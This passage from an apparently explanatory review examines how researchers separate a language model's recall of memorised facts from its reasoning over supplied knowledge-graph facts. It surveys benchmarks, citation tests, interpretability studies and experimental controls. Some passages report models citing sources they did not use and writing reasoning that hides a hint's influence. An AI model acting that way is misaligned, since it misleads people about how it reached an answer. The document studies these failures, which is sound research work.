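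This argument is unconvincing. A model that relied on the relation would write something quite different if "starred in" became "written by", so the ratio could be close to 1 for that model too. The ratio also hides how much the replies changed. Changes of 0.09 and 0.10 give the same ratio, 0.9, as changes of 0.63 and 0.70, even though only the first model nearly ignored the relation.

When "has genre" was changed to "starred actors" in a fact about the novel *Blood Promise*, the model's reply stayed the same word for word and still described the book as young adult fantasy, as one would expect if the model had relied on the entities or its own knowledge. When "written by" was changed to "sport played" in a fact about *The Apostle* and Robert Duvall, the model turned to Duvall's baseball-related roles. Okonkwo and Arpinar class this as confusion caused by the relation's wording, but the model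 evidently used the false relation, which in GRACE would count as following the data.

Three people also compared GPT-4o's replies for 100 turns without knowing which reply was based on the correct relation. They preferred the reply based on the correct relation in 53% of cases and the one based on the wrong relation in 8%. In 58%, they couldn't tell which reply came from the corrupted fact. So the relation often made a visible difference, though far from always. A model can also easily ignore the relation in this task, because it can say something sensible about Iron Man and Robert Downey Jr. from the two names alone. A question whose answer depends on the relation would be a stricter test.

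### Answers with and without the facts

A simpler approach is to ask the same questions with and without the facts. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) did this in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* with 300 claims from FactKG, a collection of true and false claims about DBpedia. The model received each claim both alone and with every triple one step away from the entities in the claim. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

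| Model | Claim only | With triples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.67 | 84.33 | 12.67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.67 | 84.00 | 9.33 |

Both gains are statistically significant, but the triples may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt with triples also contained ten worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, while the claim-only prompt had none. Worked examples can raise accuracy by themselves. A third condition with the examples but without the triples for the claim would have shown how much of the gain came from the facts.

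The gain also varied by type of claim. On the 70 claims about whether something has a certain property, GPT-4o-mini gained 34 points and GPT-4.1-mini gained 23. A model can often settle such a claim by checking whether the relation is in the list. On multi-hop claims, GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.03% both with and without the triples. Triples one step away from the named entities may not include the links that a longer chain needs, so this result may not be a failure of reasoning.

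Despite the average gain, the triples corrected 49 of GPT-4.1-mini's wrong verdicts but spoiled 21 right ones. With the triples, the model recognised 94% of the false claims but only 70% of the true ones. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that it is easier to detect that a fact is absent than to confirm that it is present. A model that rejects whatever it can't find in the list is using the data, but it will reject true claims that are missing from the graph.

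Even a well-matched comparison shows only an average effect. If a model gets a claim right both without and with the triples, it may have used the triples the second time or recalled the answer again.

### Correct, reached and supported answers

Researchers can also check what a system retrieved before it answered, as HiddenPathQA does by scoring the retrieved paths. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes finer distinctions for agents that search a graph over several rounds. An answer is correct if it matches the right answer, and reached if the right answer appears somewhere in what the graph returned. It is supported if the retrieved triples are enough to derive it, meaning that the question's formal query gives the right answer when run on those triples alone.

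Evidence coverage measures how much of the known supporting evidence the agent found:

coverage = (supporting triples retrieved) / (all supporting triples)

Answering the question about Ryan Reynolds requires two triples, one for his birthplace, Vancouver, and one for the city's namesake, George Vancouver. Suppose three agents all answer "George Vancouver".

| Triples retrieved | Correct | Reached | Supported | Coverage |
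|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace only | Yes | No | No | 1/2 |
| Origin of the city's name only | Yes | Yes | No | 1/2 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2/2 |

The first agent recalled who the city was named after. The second recalled where Reynolds was born and went straight to Vancouver. All three would get full marks for accuracy.

Plan-on-Graph shows such a gap on GTSQA, a set of questions with known supporting triples. Its first answer was right for 39.33% of questions, but the graph returned the right answer for only 35.70%. So at least 9.2% of its correct answers (3.63/39.33) never appeared in any result from the graph. The true share could be higher, because the graph may have returned the right answer to some questions that the system still got wrong.

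Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to training that rewards only right answers. They generated questions and their supporting triples, and used these to train small models as agents that search the graph. An agent earned a reward the first time it retrieved each supporting triple. The table compares their 4-billion-parameter agent with a version trained without this reward. All figures are percentages.

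| Training | WikiWebQuestions, correct | WikiWebQuestions, coverage | GTSQA, correct | GTSQA, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without evidence reward | 74.35 | 72.91 | 46.97 | 51.43 |
| With evidence reward | 76.93 | 78.34 | 50.52 | 58.64 |

Both versions had the same starting model and training data, and the gains are several times larger than the variation between three training runs. The reward therefore very likely caused the increase in coverage, which was 5.4 points on one benchmark and 7.2 on the other. Better evidence may explain the smaller increase in correct answers, but the reward may also have made the agent better at searching in general.

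Coverage has two weaknesses as evidence of use. An agent that finds a different but equally valid route to the answer gets a low score. More importantly, complete coverage shows only that the agent could have based its answer on the graph. An agent can retrieve both triples about Reynolds and still answer from memory, and it may even have recalled George Vancouver first and then searched until it found him.

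### Checking whether an answer follows

In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) test, without relying on a language model's judgement, whether the supplied facts yield an answer. Their derivability check first predicts which relations a question asks about. For questions written by people, it finds the most similar training questions, whose chains of relations are known, and selects a chain by vote. For "who did vladimir lenin marry?", the selected chain leads from Lenin to a marriage record and then to a spouse. The check follows this chain through the supplied facts and reaches Nadezhda Krupskaya, so the facts pass.

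For held-out test questions, the derived answer was right in 81.5% of passing cases on WebQSP and 62.1% on the harder ComplexWebQuestions. When Jwa and colleagues also required the chain to lead to exactly one answer, accuracy rose to 89.8% and 95.9%, but only 17.6% and 4.9% of questions met both conditions.

A pass can be misleading for three reasons. First, the predicted chain may not match what the question means. On WebQSP, it matched the annotated chain for 79.3% of the questions that passed. Second, the check does not test for contradictions, and it passed 99.9% of contexts to which the researchers had added a conflicting fact. Third, it cannot detect a false fact that is already in the graph and lies on the chosen path, because the wrong answer then follows from that path.

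If a model answers correctly but the check fails, that is also only weak evidence of recall, because the supplied facts may still have been sufficient. The check passed only 45.6% of the test questions in WebQSP and 11.8% of those in ComplexWebQuestions, often failing because it had no suitable chain to follow.

The check is most useful for choosing cases to study. Once experimenters know that a set of facts is sufficient, they can delete a necessary one and see whether the model's answer changes, as it should if the model depends on those facts. When the facts for WebQSP questions lacked a necessary one, the open models in the study answered correctly from their own knowledge in at most 4.7% of cases.

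### What a citation proves

Many systems ask the model to cite the facts behind its answer. In the FactKG experiment, every reply to a prompt with triples cited some of them, on average 6.3 of the 36.7 supplied. Upadhyay and colleagues describe this as "genuine evidence engagement", but they list as a limitation that a citation alone doesn't show that the cited triples support the verdict.

A model can cite a source that supports its answer without having used that source. It can answer from memory and then attach a source that fits. Wallat and colleagues called this post-rationalisation, and distinguished a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used.

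Khan and Bhuyan (2026) adapted Wallat's test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using text passages instead of triples. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. In one case, the model correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

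The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

These figures show that small changes in wording can change which source a model cites without changing its answer. They don't directly count unfaithful citations, though. Some of the switches may have been reasonable, because the added words made the cartoon summary a slightly more plausible source. A citation that didn't change may also have been added after the answer was produced.

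A model's written reasoning has the same weakness. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave models hints and found that about one in four of the DeepSeek-R1 replies influenced by a hint did not acknowledge it in the reasoning. The reasoning may also omit that the model recalled the answer.

Asking for evidence first doesn't solve the problem. When Canedo required models to list their triples before answering, the share of cited triples that were in the supplied data rose by 2.8 percentage points, but F1 fell by 0.021. A more direct test of a citation would be to change only the cited triple and see whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the answer depends on that triple. Otherwise, the model may never have used the triple, or it may have used the original but answered from memory when the altered version contradicted what it had memorised.

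## What do the insides of the models show?

Changing a cited triple can show that an answer depends on it, but not how the model used it. Researchers who have a model's weights can study the computation between the input and the answer. They have found mechanisms that handle arbitrary names in a fairly abstract way, and some evidence that models use partly different weights to recall facts. But most of these experiments used tasks much simpler than answering questions over a knowledge graph.

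This research uses a few standard terms:

- **Activations** are the numbers a model computes for each token, layer by layer, as it processes its input.
- **Attention heads** are parts of a layer that carry information from one token's activations to another's.
- **A probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as an entity's identity, from the activations.
- **A causal intervention** changes some of the activations or weights and measures how the model's answer changes.

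A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. An intervention can show whether the answer depends on that information.

### The same score from different computations

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt contained one complete pattern and the first two tokens of another. In an ABA pattern, the third token repeats the first, so "tok13 tok49 tok13 tok7 tok22" continues with tok7. In an ABB pattern, the third token repeats the second, so "tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22" continues with tok22.

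In some training sets, any token could be an A or a B. In others, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, which allows a shortcut that doesn't require noticing which tokens match. If the third token is one of the A tokens, the answer is the first token of the unfinished pattern. Models trained on either kind of data scored almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind.

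Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the activations and added the ABB average. A model that represents the pattern separately from the tokens should then complete the prompt as if it were ABB. Models trained with no fixed roles for tokens did this in 98% of cases, while models trained with a fixed role for every token almost never did.

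The difference can matter for new data. When Li and Webb swapped the A and B tokens at test time, models trained on fixed roles with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed. With larger vocabularies, even models trained on fixed roles passed, although the intervention seems to have failed on them too. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that a model represents the pattern in some other form.

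### How a model keeps track of which facts belong together

Suppose a model reads that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, it has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it works as follows:

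1. The model assigns each pair a marker, or binding ID, that doesn't depend on the names in the pair.
2. It adds one marker to the activations for Alice and France, and another to those for Bob and Thailand.
3. When the question mentions Bob, the model finds the country with the same marker as Bob.

In symbols, the activation for a name is a sum:

activation(Thailand, pair 2) = f(Thailand) + b(2)

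Here f(Thailand) represents the country and b(2) is the marker for the second pair. If this is right, an experimenter can swap the markers without changing the names. Feng and Steinhardt did this in LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023, by adding b(2) − b(1) to the activations for France and subtracting it from those for Thailand. Accuracy, judged by the original text, fell from 99–100% to 0–3%. If the swap had only disrupted the model, accuracy would have fallen to about 50%, because there were only two possible answers, so the model must have been pairing Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the people's markers as well restored accuracy to 97–99%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

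Markers from one task can also work in another. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the task's own markers with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with markers from a task about fruits and 71% with markers from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for the task's own markers and 33% for guessing. With markers from a set of biographies, it was only 47%. The mechanism isn't universal, since the model used a different method for one question-answering task.

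A symbolic reasoner needs a marker that doesn't depend on names, and such a marker could in principle connect 139 with 14 as easily as Bob with Thailand. But the question about Bob also requires recall, because the text never mentions Bangkok. If "Thailand" were replaced with 5297, the model could bind Bob to 5297 correctly and still be unable to name the city.

### Longer lists

Lists with more than a few pairs are harder. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using texts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea." They found three ways in which a model retrieves what Tim loves:

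- **By position:** the model finds that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the item from that group.
- **By name:** it retrieves the item that it has bound to the name "Tim".
- **By pointer:** an earlier step has already produced a pointer to "tea", and the model follows it.

To separate the effects of position, name and pointer, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, choosing prompts for which each method would give a different answer. In lists of 20 groups, position largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from nearby groups. The name and the pointer partly made up for this. A formula combining all three methods predicted the output of Gemma 2 2B with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored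 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the groups as equally likely.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then added filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the name had less influence and position became less precise, particularly in the first half of the list. They suggest this could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

A knowledge graph is a much harder case than these lists. KG-LLM-Bench put 200 triples in a prompt, ten times the number of groups in the longest list. Each entity in the lists also belonged to only one group, whereas an entity in a graph, such as 139, may appear in many triples, and the model has to pick the one with the right relation. Retrieval by name could also suffer if the names are as similar as GO:0060219 and GO:0060519. Similar names might explain some of the loss on shortest-path problems, where random numbers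 hurt performance although there was nothing to recall, but neither study of binding tested opaque IDs.

### From words to variables and back

Binding keeps facts apart but doesn't derive new ones. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for a mechanism that applies a rule. They gave Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, two complete patterns and one unfinished one, all made of randomly chosen words. For example, after "cat pen cat", "sun hat sun", "key box", the next word should be "key". The model was right 95% of the time.

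The researchers found three stages, each involving a different set of attention heads:

1. **Words to variables.** In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words within each complete pattern. The third word of "cat pen cat" matches the first, so they represent it as an A, whatever the word is.
2. **Completing the pattern.** In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the two examples to predict that the next item is also an A.
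3. **Variables to words.** In the later layers, "retrieval heads" find the A in the unfinished pattern and produce "key".

If the second stage worked only with A and B, this would be a small case of symbolic inference, and renaming the words would change nothing until the last stage. Two interventions support this account. First, Yang and colleagues copied activations between prompts in which the same word played different roles. The prediction shifted towards the answer that fitted the new role, so the activations carried the role and not just the word. Second, as they disabled the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, whereas disabling the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all the heads were disabled.

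The variables aren't fully abstract, because the heads in the first two stages also kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why content affects how well models reason. That would fit the behavioural results, in which models could apply rules to random strings but did worse with misleading words. However, nobody has traced those errors to these heads.

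Li and Webb replicated only part of the mechanism. Their small models developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. Instead, the models kept the two tokens of the unfinished pattern in separate parts of the activations, and the rule determined which one became the output. Taylor Webb co-wrote both papers, so the replication isn't fully independent.

Their training experiments suggest that such mechanisms depend more on varied data than on the model's design, probably because shortcuts based on particular tokens stop working when many tokens fill the same role. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the intervention on the third token changed the answer as expected in 5% of cases after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. With two rules, the rate got close to 100% only when the vocabulary had at least 500 tokens. Even a network without attention reached 100% when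 the vocabulary was large.

The family rule from BRINK is much more complicated than the ABA pattern. To infer brotherOf(139, 205) from fatherOf(139, 14) and uncleOf(205, 14), a model has to distinguish three variables, join the two facts through the child (14) and use the meanings of the relations. The ABA task has two variables and one step, and its only relation is whether two words are the same.

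### What recall looks like inside a model

Binding connects Bob with Thailand for a single prompt, and the connection exists only in the activations, whereas the fact that Bangkok is Thailand's capital is stored in the weights. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of how models retrieve such stored content, using BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019).

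Haviv and colleagues collected 814 idioms such as "play it by ear", whose last word is hard to guess without having seen the phrase. At each layer, they converted the activations into a ranking of possible words. When GPT-2 completed an idiom correctly, the right word started thousands of places down the ranking and climbed nearly to the top in the earlier layers, while its probability stayed low. In the later layers, the probability rose sharply to over 60%. For ordinary Wikipedia text, the probability ended at around 20% and the two phases were less distinct. The same phases appeared when models correctly completed facts, such as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. Disabling neurons in the early layers, but not the upper ones, harmed recall.

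The two phases are weak evidence of recall in a new case. Haviv and colleagues attribute the higher final probability partly to an idiom having one correct ending, when most sentences could continue in many ways. A lookup in a graph can also have only one right answer. Haviv and colleagues compared recalled words with ordinary predictions, not with answers copied from a prompt, so the pattern may not show whether a model recalled the name Jaxon Bieber or read it in a triple.

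A better test would use two models that differ only in whether they were trained on a fact. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released such pairs in *Hubble*, at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on extra texts, including artificial biographies built from YAGO, a public knowledge graph. They chose at random how often each text appeared, up to 256 times. If an internal pattern indicates recall, it should appear for these biographies only in the model trained on them.

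### A direction for reasoning

Other researchers have tried to separate recall from reasoning within one model. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions of both kinds. At each layer, they computed

r = (average activation on reasoning questions) − (average activation on recall questions)

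The reasoning questions included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the recall questions included PopQA. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question required, and the researchers used these ratings to divide the benchmark. A question's position along r agreed well with GPT-4o's rating (rank correlation 0.84 for Llama-3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B).

They then shifted the activations towards reasoning for the reasoning questions and towards recall for the others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

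| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

All these scores rose, but outside MMLU-Pro most rose by only a few points. The direction clearly affects performance, but this doesn't show that it switches the model between reasoning and recall. The researchers chose which way to shift based on the type of question, and tuned the size of the shift on separate data. The direction might represent something simpler, such as whether a question calls for a calculation.

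The labels are also debatable. One "recall" question asks how fast a sound wave with frequency 4f travels if a wave with frequency f travels at speed v. The model's step-by-step answer was v/4, which is wrong, and after a shift towards recall it correctly answered v. But a person could also get v by reasoning from what determines the speed of sound.

A shift away from reasoning is more informative, because it shows which tasks it harms. The shift lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with changed numbers and other details, than on the original problems. A small shift slightly improved accuracy on the originals. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised some of GSM8K. That is plausible, but the variants may also be easier to disrupt.

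### Removing the weights that few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a model's weights in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and the curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, the curvature is high in directions that matter for many of them and close to zero in directions that matter only for a single memorised passage, though it may be high for that passage alone.

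They estimated the average curvature for OLMo-2-7B from about 20 million tokens of text, then removed the flattest directions from parts of three layers. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99 |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

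For structured data, it is useful to compare questions with and without a source. The model lost at most 7% of its accuracy when it could read the source, but 14–26% when it had to recall the answer. This is good evidence that reading and recall rely on partly different weights. The separation is far from complete, because the model kept most of its factual recall. Its accuracy barely changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies.

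The drop in mathematics came at least partly from arithmetic errors. In one problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original up to the final sum, then calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had memorised sums or needed rarely used weights for exact calculation.

Maths behaved more like recall in this experiment, whereas Hong and colleagues had counted it as reasoning. Both studies included OLMo-2-7B, so a difference between models doesn't explain the contrast. A more likely reason is that a word problem needs both a plan and some arithmetic, and the edit damaged only the arithmetic. Sorting whole tasks into "reasoning" and "memory" will therefore misclassify parts of many tasks, including questions over a graph that ask for a count or a total.

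### Models that never learned the names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to stop models from memorising facts about entities. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text, but for one model in each pair they replaced names with placeholders, so "Barack Obama was born in" might become "PERSON74 was born in". A name kept its placeholder throughout a document, but PERSON74 could refer to someone else in the next. They left dates and numbers unchanged, and the program that replaced the names missed 10–13% of them. At test time, they anonymised the questions and texts in the same way and put the real names back into the answers.

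The table shows the average scores for a design with 1.7 billion parameters. The models were trained on 2.5 billion tokens and then on practice questions for each benchmark. The factual questions came with the relevant text, while the closed-book questions did not.

| Share of detected names replaced in training | Factual questions with text | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| 50% | 44.5 | 20.9 |
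| 75% | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All | 48.1 | 2.9 |

(The paper's separate scores for the four factual benchmarks average 50.6 without replacement and 55.6 with all names replaced, but the gain is still 5 points.)

The fully anonymised model could recall almost nothing about named entities, but it answered questions about supplied text better than the standard model. So a model can learn to answer questions about a text without storing facts about the entities in it. A probe also found less information about entities in the anonymised model's activations, identifying them with 52.1% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for the standard model.

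It is less clear that weaker recall caused the better reading. Replacing half of the names lowered the closed-book score by 13.2 points but raised the factual score by only 1.4. When Cohen and colleagues gave a standard model further training on anonymised text, its factual score rose by 3.7 points, although its closed-book score fell by just 5.6. The placeholders may have made the task easier, because they are short and show what type of thing they stand for, whereas the standard model had to write out full names. The anonymised model's score on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, fell from 93.8 to 89.6 when real names were restored at test time.

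The experiment also provides little evidence about multi-step inference. The nearest test is StrategyQA, a set of multi-step questions on which the anonymised model scored 66.7% and the standard model 61.8%, compared with about 50% for guessing. These questions also need general knowledge, which anonymising leaves largely intact, so the gain can't be attributed to combining facts from the text.

One example in the paper does require joining two facts. The claim is that the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles, with the city's name replaced by GPE861 (GPE is the code for countries, cities and states). The evidence states that PERSON442 portrayed PERSON286, who is Jack, and was born in GPE861. The anonymised model accepted the claim, while the standard model replied that there wasn't enough information. Answering the family question requires the same kind of join, but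 this is a single example that the researchers selected. They did not test how accuracy changes with the number of steps, or what happens when the fact that states the answer is deleted.

### How far this carries over to large graphs and current systems

The evidence on binding and symbolic mechanisms comes partly from models with about 70 billion parameters, so these mechanisms aren't limited to tiny networks. The attempts to separate recall from reasoning used models with at most 9 billion parameters. The anonymised models had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained on at most 20 billion tokens, and Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for models trained on trillions of tokens.

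The simplicity of the tasks is a bigger limitation than the size of the models. Most experiments on mechanisms supplied a few short facts or patterns and required one step. Answering a question over a large graph also requires a search, which these experiments did not test.

Current systems also tend to write out intermediate steps before answering. Once a model has written "139 is the father of 14", that sentence becomes part of its input, so the model can split a long derivation into shorter ones. The mechanisms described here might explain some of those steps, but not how the model chooses them or detects mistakes. Outside researchers can't check this in systems such as GPT-5 because these interventions require access to the model's activations or weights.

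With an open model, researchers could at least test how it answers the two-step family question. Suppose the prompt contains fatherOf(139, 14), uncleOf(205, 14) and uncleOf(310, 27), and the model correctly names 205 as 139's brother. They could replace the activations for 14 in the fatherOf triple with those for 27. If the model reaches its answer through the child, it should now answer 310.

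## What controls does a sound experiment need?

Anyone who can send a model questions can run a controlled renaming test, whereas swapping activations requires access to the model's weights. The test needs at least six conditions, because a single comparison of names with IDs can't separate the effects of recall, retrieval and difficulty handling the IDs. It also needs evidence that the changed questions have the same answers as the originals and are no harder. This is easy to neglect, and two well-publicised reasoning tests included changed questions that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key.

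### Six conditions for the same questions

Suppose a researcher takes 100 questions about well-known people from a public knowledge graph. Each can be answered by combining two facts, and the researcher has deleted the triple that states the answer. The entities have either their real names or opaque IDs, and the relations keep their names for now. The model receives no facts, the facts that a retriever finds, or exactly the facts needed (the gold path). It answers every question under all six combinations. HiddenPathQA has the same layout, but the numbers below are hypothetical.

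| Facts supplied | Right with real names | Right with opaque IDs | Loss from renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Retrieved | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Gold path | 92 | 88 | 4 |

Different comparisons measure different things:

- **Recall:** 40 − 2 = 38. Without any facts, the model can answer only from memory, from hints in the names or by guessing, and the IDs leave only guessing.
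- **Inference:** 88 − 2 = 86. The model can't recall anything about an opaque ID, so this gain must come from the supplied facts.
- **Retrieval:** 88 − 45 = 43. This is the cost of having to find the facts. The same subtraction with real names gives only 22, because the model can recall some answers when the search fails.

The 38 and the 86 measure what the model can do with each source. It will be able to answer many questions from either one, so adding the two figures makes no sense. They also don't show which source the model used when it had real names and the gold path.

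As with HiddenPathQA, the 25-point loss with search is the hardest to interpret, but a log of what the search returned can separate its causes. Suppose the search found the full path for 58 questions with real names and 50 with IDs. The formula used for HiddenPathQA, which combines the gold-path and closed-book scores, then gives

- with names: 58 × 0.92 + 42 × 0.40 ≈ 70
- with IDs: 50 × 0.88 + 50 × 0.02 = 45

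These match the table, and the loss divides as follows:

- Lost backup: 42 × (0.40 − 0.02) ≈ 16
- Worse search: 8 × (0.88 − 0.02) ≈ 7
- Harder reading: 58 × (0.92 − 0.88) ≈ 2

In this example, most of the loss comes from the model being unable to use answers it has memorised, not from searching or reasoning. The calculation assumes that the model recalls answers equally often whether or not the search succeeds. That may be wrong, because famous people are both easier to recall and better connected in the graph. The researcher can check this by counting in the log how many of the 42 failed searches still ended in a right answer.

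The researcher has to repeat the closed-book condition for every new model. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 set of multi-hop questions designed to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Llama-3.3-70B, released in 2024, scores over 26% F1 on it without the text.

### Controls and what they exclude

Even the result of the comparison meant to test inference has other possible explanations. A model could score 88 in the gold-path condition with IDs without inferring anything, for example if a stored fact still gives the answer.

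| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Delete every fact that states the answer | The model looked the answer up |
| Add irrelevant facts to the gold path | The model named the only entity left |
| Have a program answer the renamed questions from the supplied facts | Renaming made some questions unanswerable |
| Replace the relation names in a separate condition | The model relied on what words like "uncle" mean |
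| Rename a task with nothing to recall | The IDs are hard to read or copy |
| Alter a fact that leads to the answer | The model ignored the facts and recalled the answer |
| Use several random renamings | One set of IDs was unusually easy, hard or revealing |
| Ask the unchanged questions again | The model's answers vary anyway |
| Score whole answers and check a sample by hand | The scoring program misread the replies |
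| Give both versions to people | The changed questions are ambiguous or harder |
| Compare results question by question | The difference is due to chance |

Deleting the expected triple isn't enough, as the surviving spouse triple in BRINK showed. AMIE3's rules identify which facts imply an answer, but the graph may also contain that answer in different words. Jo and Choi therefore looked for any direct link between the two entities. One draft question asked what disease thalidomide can help with. The intended path ran from the drug to a protein, then to a gene, and then to multiple myeloma. Wikidata also records directly that thalidomide treats multiple myeloma, so they rejected the question. A second version with the direct evidence left in is also worth running, because a model that succeeds only on that version can look facts up but can't infer them.

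The gold path can also give away the answer. For the question about 139's brother, the path is fatherOf(139, 14) and uncleOf(205, 14). The question already mentions 139, and 14 appears in both triples, so a model could pick 205 by elimination. Adding motherOf(88, 14) and uncleOf(310, 27) would make elimination much harder. A model that names anyone connected to 14 might then choose 88, and one that names any uncle might choose 310.

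Replacing relation names with meaningless ones works best with four versions of the same questions, which keep the original names, replace only the entities, replace only the relations, or replace both. All four prompts should include the rule. If only the prompts with meaningless relation names included it, they would differ from the others in more than their names.

The researcher can measure how much difficulty the IDs themselves add by inventing a family and presenting it once with invented names and once with the same kind of IDs as in the main test. No model has facts about this family to recall. If the score is 3 points lower with the IDs, most of the 4-point loss in the gold-path row probably comes from handling them. If the score is no lower, the 4-point loss may well reflect some help from recall, provided the two tasks are similar in length and number of entities.

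An altered fact, such as the one that moved Ryan Reynolds's birthplace to Sydney, is needed when the test uses real names and the gold path, because recall and inference would otherwise lead to the same answer. The prompt should tell the model to accept the supplied facts, since otherwise it could reasonably reject a false one.

### When a change of wording makes a question harder

A model may do worse on a changed question because the new version is harder. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*. Their benchmark, LogiQAte, has 1,108 questions about formal logic, family relations, number series and directions, which they reworded in ways meant to preserve the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models from 2025, which were given no worked examples. The family row uses the longer of two kinds of rewording.

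| Task | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, reworded | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 98 | 56 | 82 | 69 |
| Family relations | 52 | 45 | 49 | 21 |
| Number series | 77 | 60 | 28 | 6 |
| Directions | 64 | 44 | 29 | 17 |

Across six larger models and three ways of prompting, scores fell by an average of 19% to 49% of the original score. Claude's fall from 28% to 6% on number series is therefore a 79% drop, although it is only 22 percentage points, and GPT-5's 42-point fall on logic is a 43% drop.

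Two students averaged up to 99% on both the original and the reworded questions. Borah and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface patterns and don't really understand the questions. The student scores are evidence that people can solve the reworded questions, but they come from only two people and don't show that the two versions are equally hard for a model.

Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. In one puzzle, V points to a boy and says he is the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes him V's brother. The reworded version replaces "grandfather" with "great-grandfather's only grandson". That phrase normally means V's father, so the boy becomes the son of V's father's only son. If V is a man, the boy is his own son, as GPT-5 answered. If V is a woman, the boy is her nephew. The correct answer in the key is still "brother", so GPT-5's answer is marked wrong.

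This mistake probably isn't the only one. The list of substitutions allows "father's grandson" to replace both "son" and "nephew", but one phrase can't be equivalent to both. Two annotators checked the family puzzles and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.90), but both passed the puzzle about V, so close agreement doesn't rule out shared oversights. For the logic questions, Borah and colleagues also used a theorem prover, which is a stronger check. If the students really scored 99% against this key, either faulty puzzles are rare or the students worked out the intended meaning.

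Other rewordings kept the same answer but added steps to reach it. A walk of 5 km north and 3 km east became a route with six stretches and several rules about when to turn. In some number series, 32-character codes replaced the digits, so the model had to decode them before it could look for the pattern. A fairer comparison for the longer walk would be a plainly worded puzzle that also has six stretches. Any remaining drop in accuracy would then be due to the wording.

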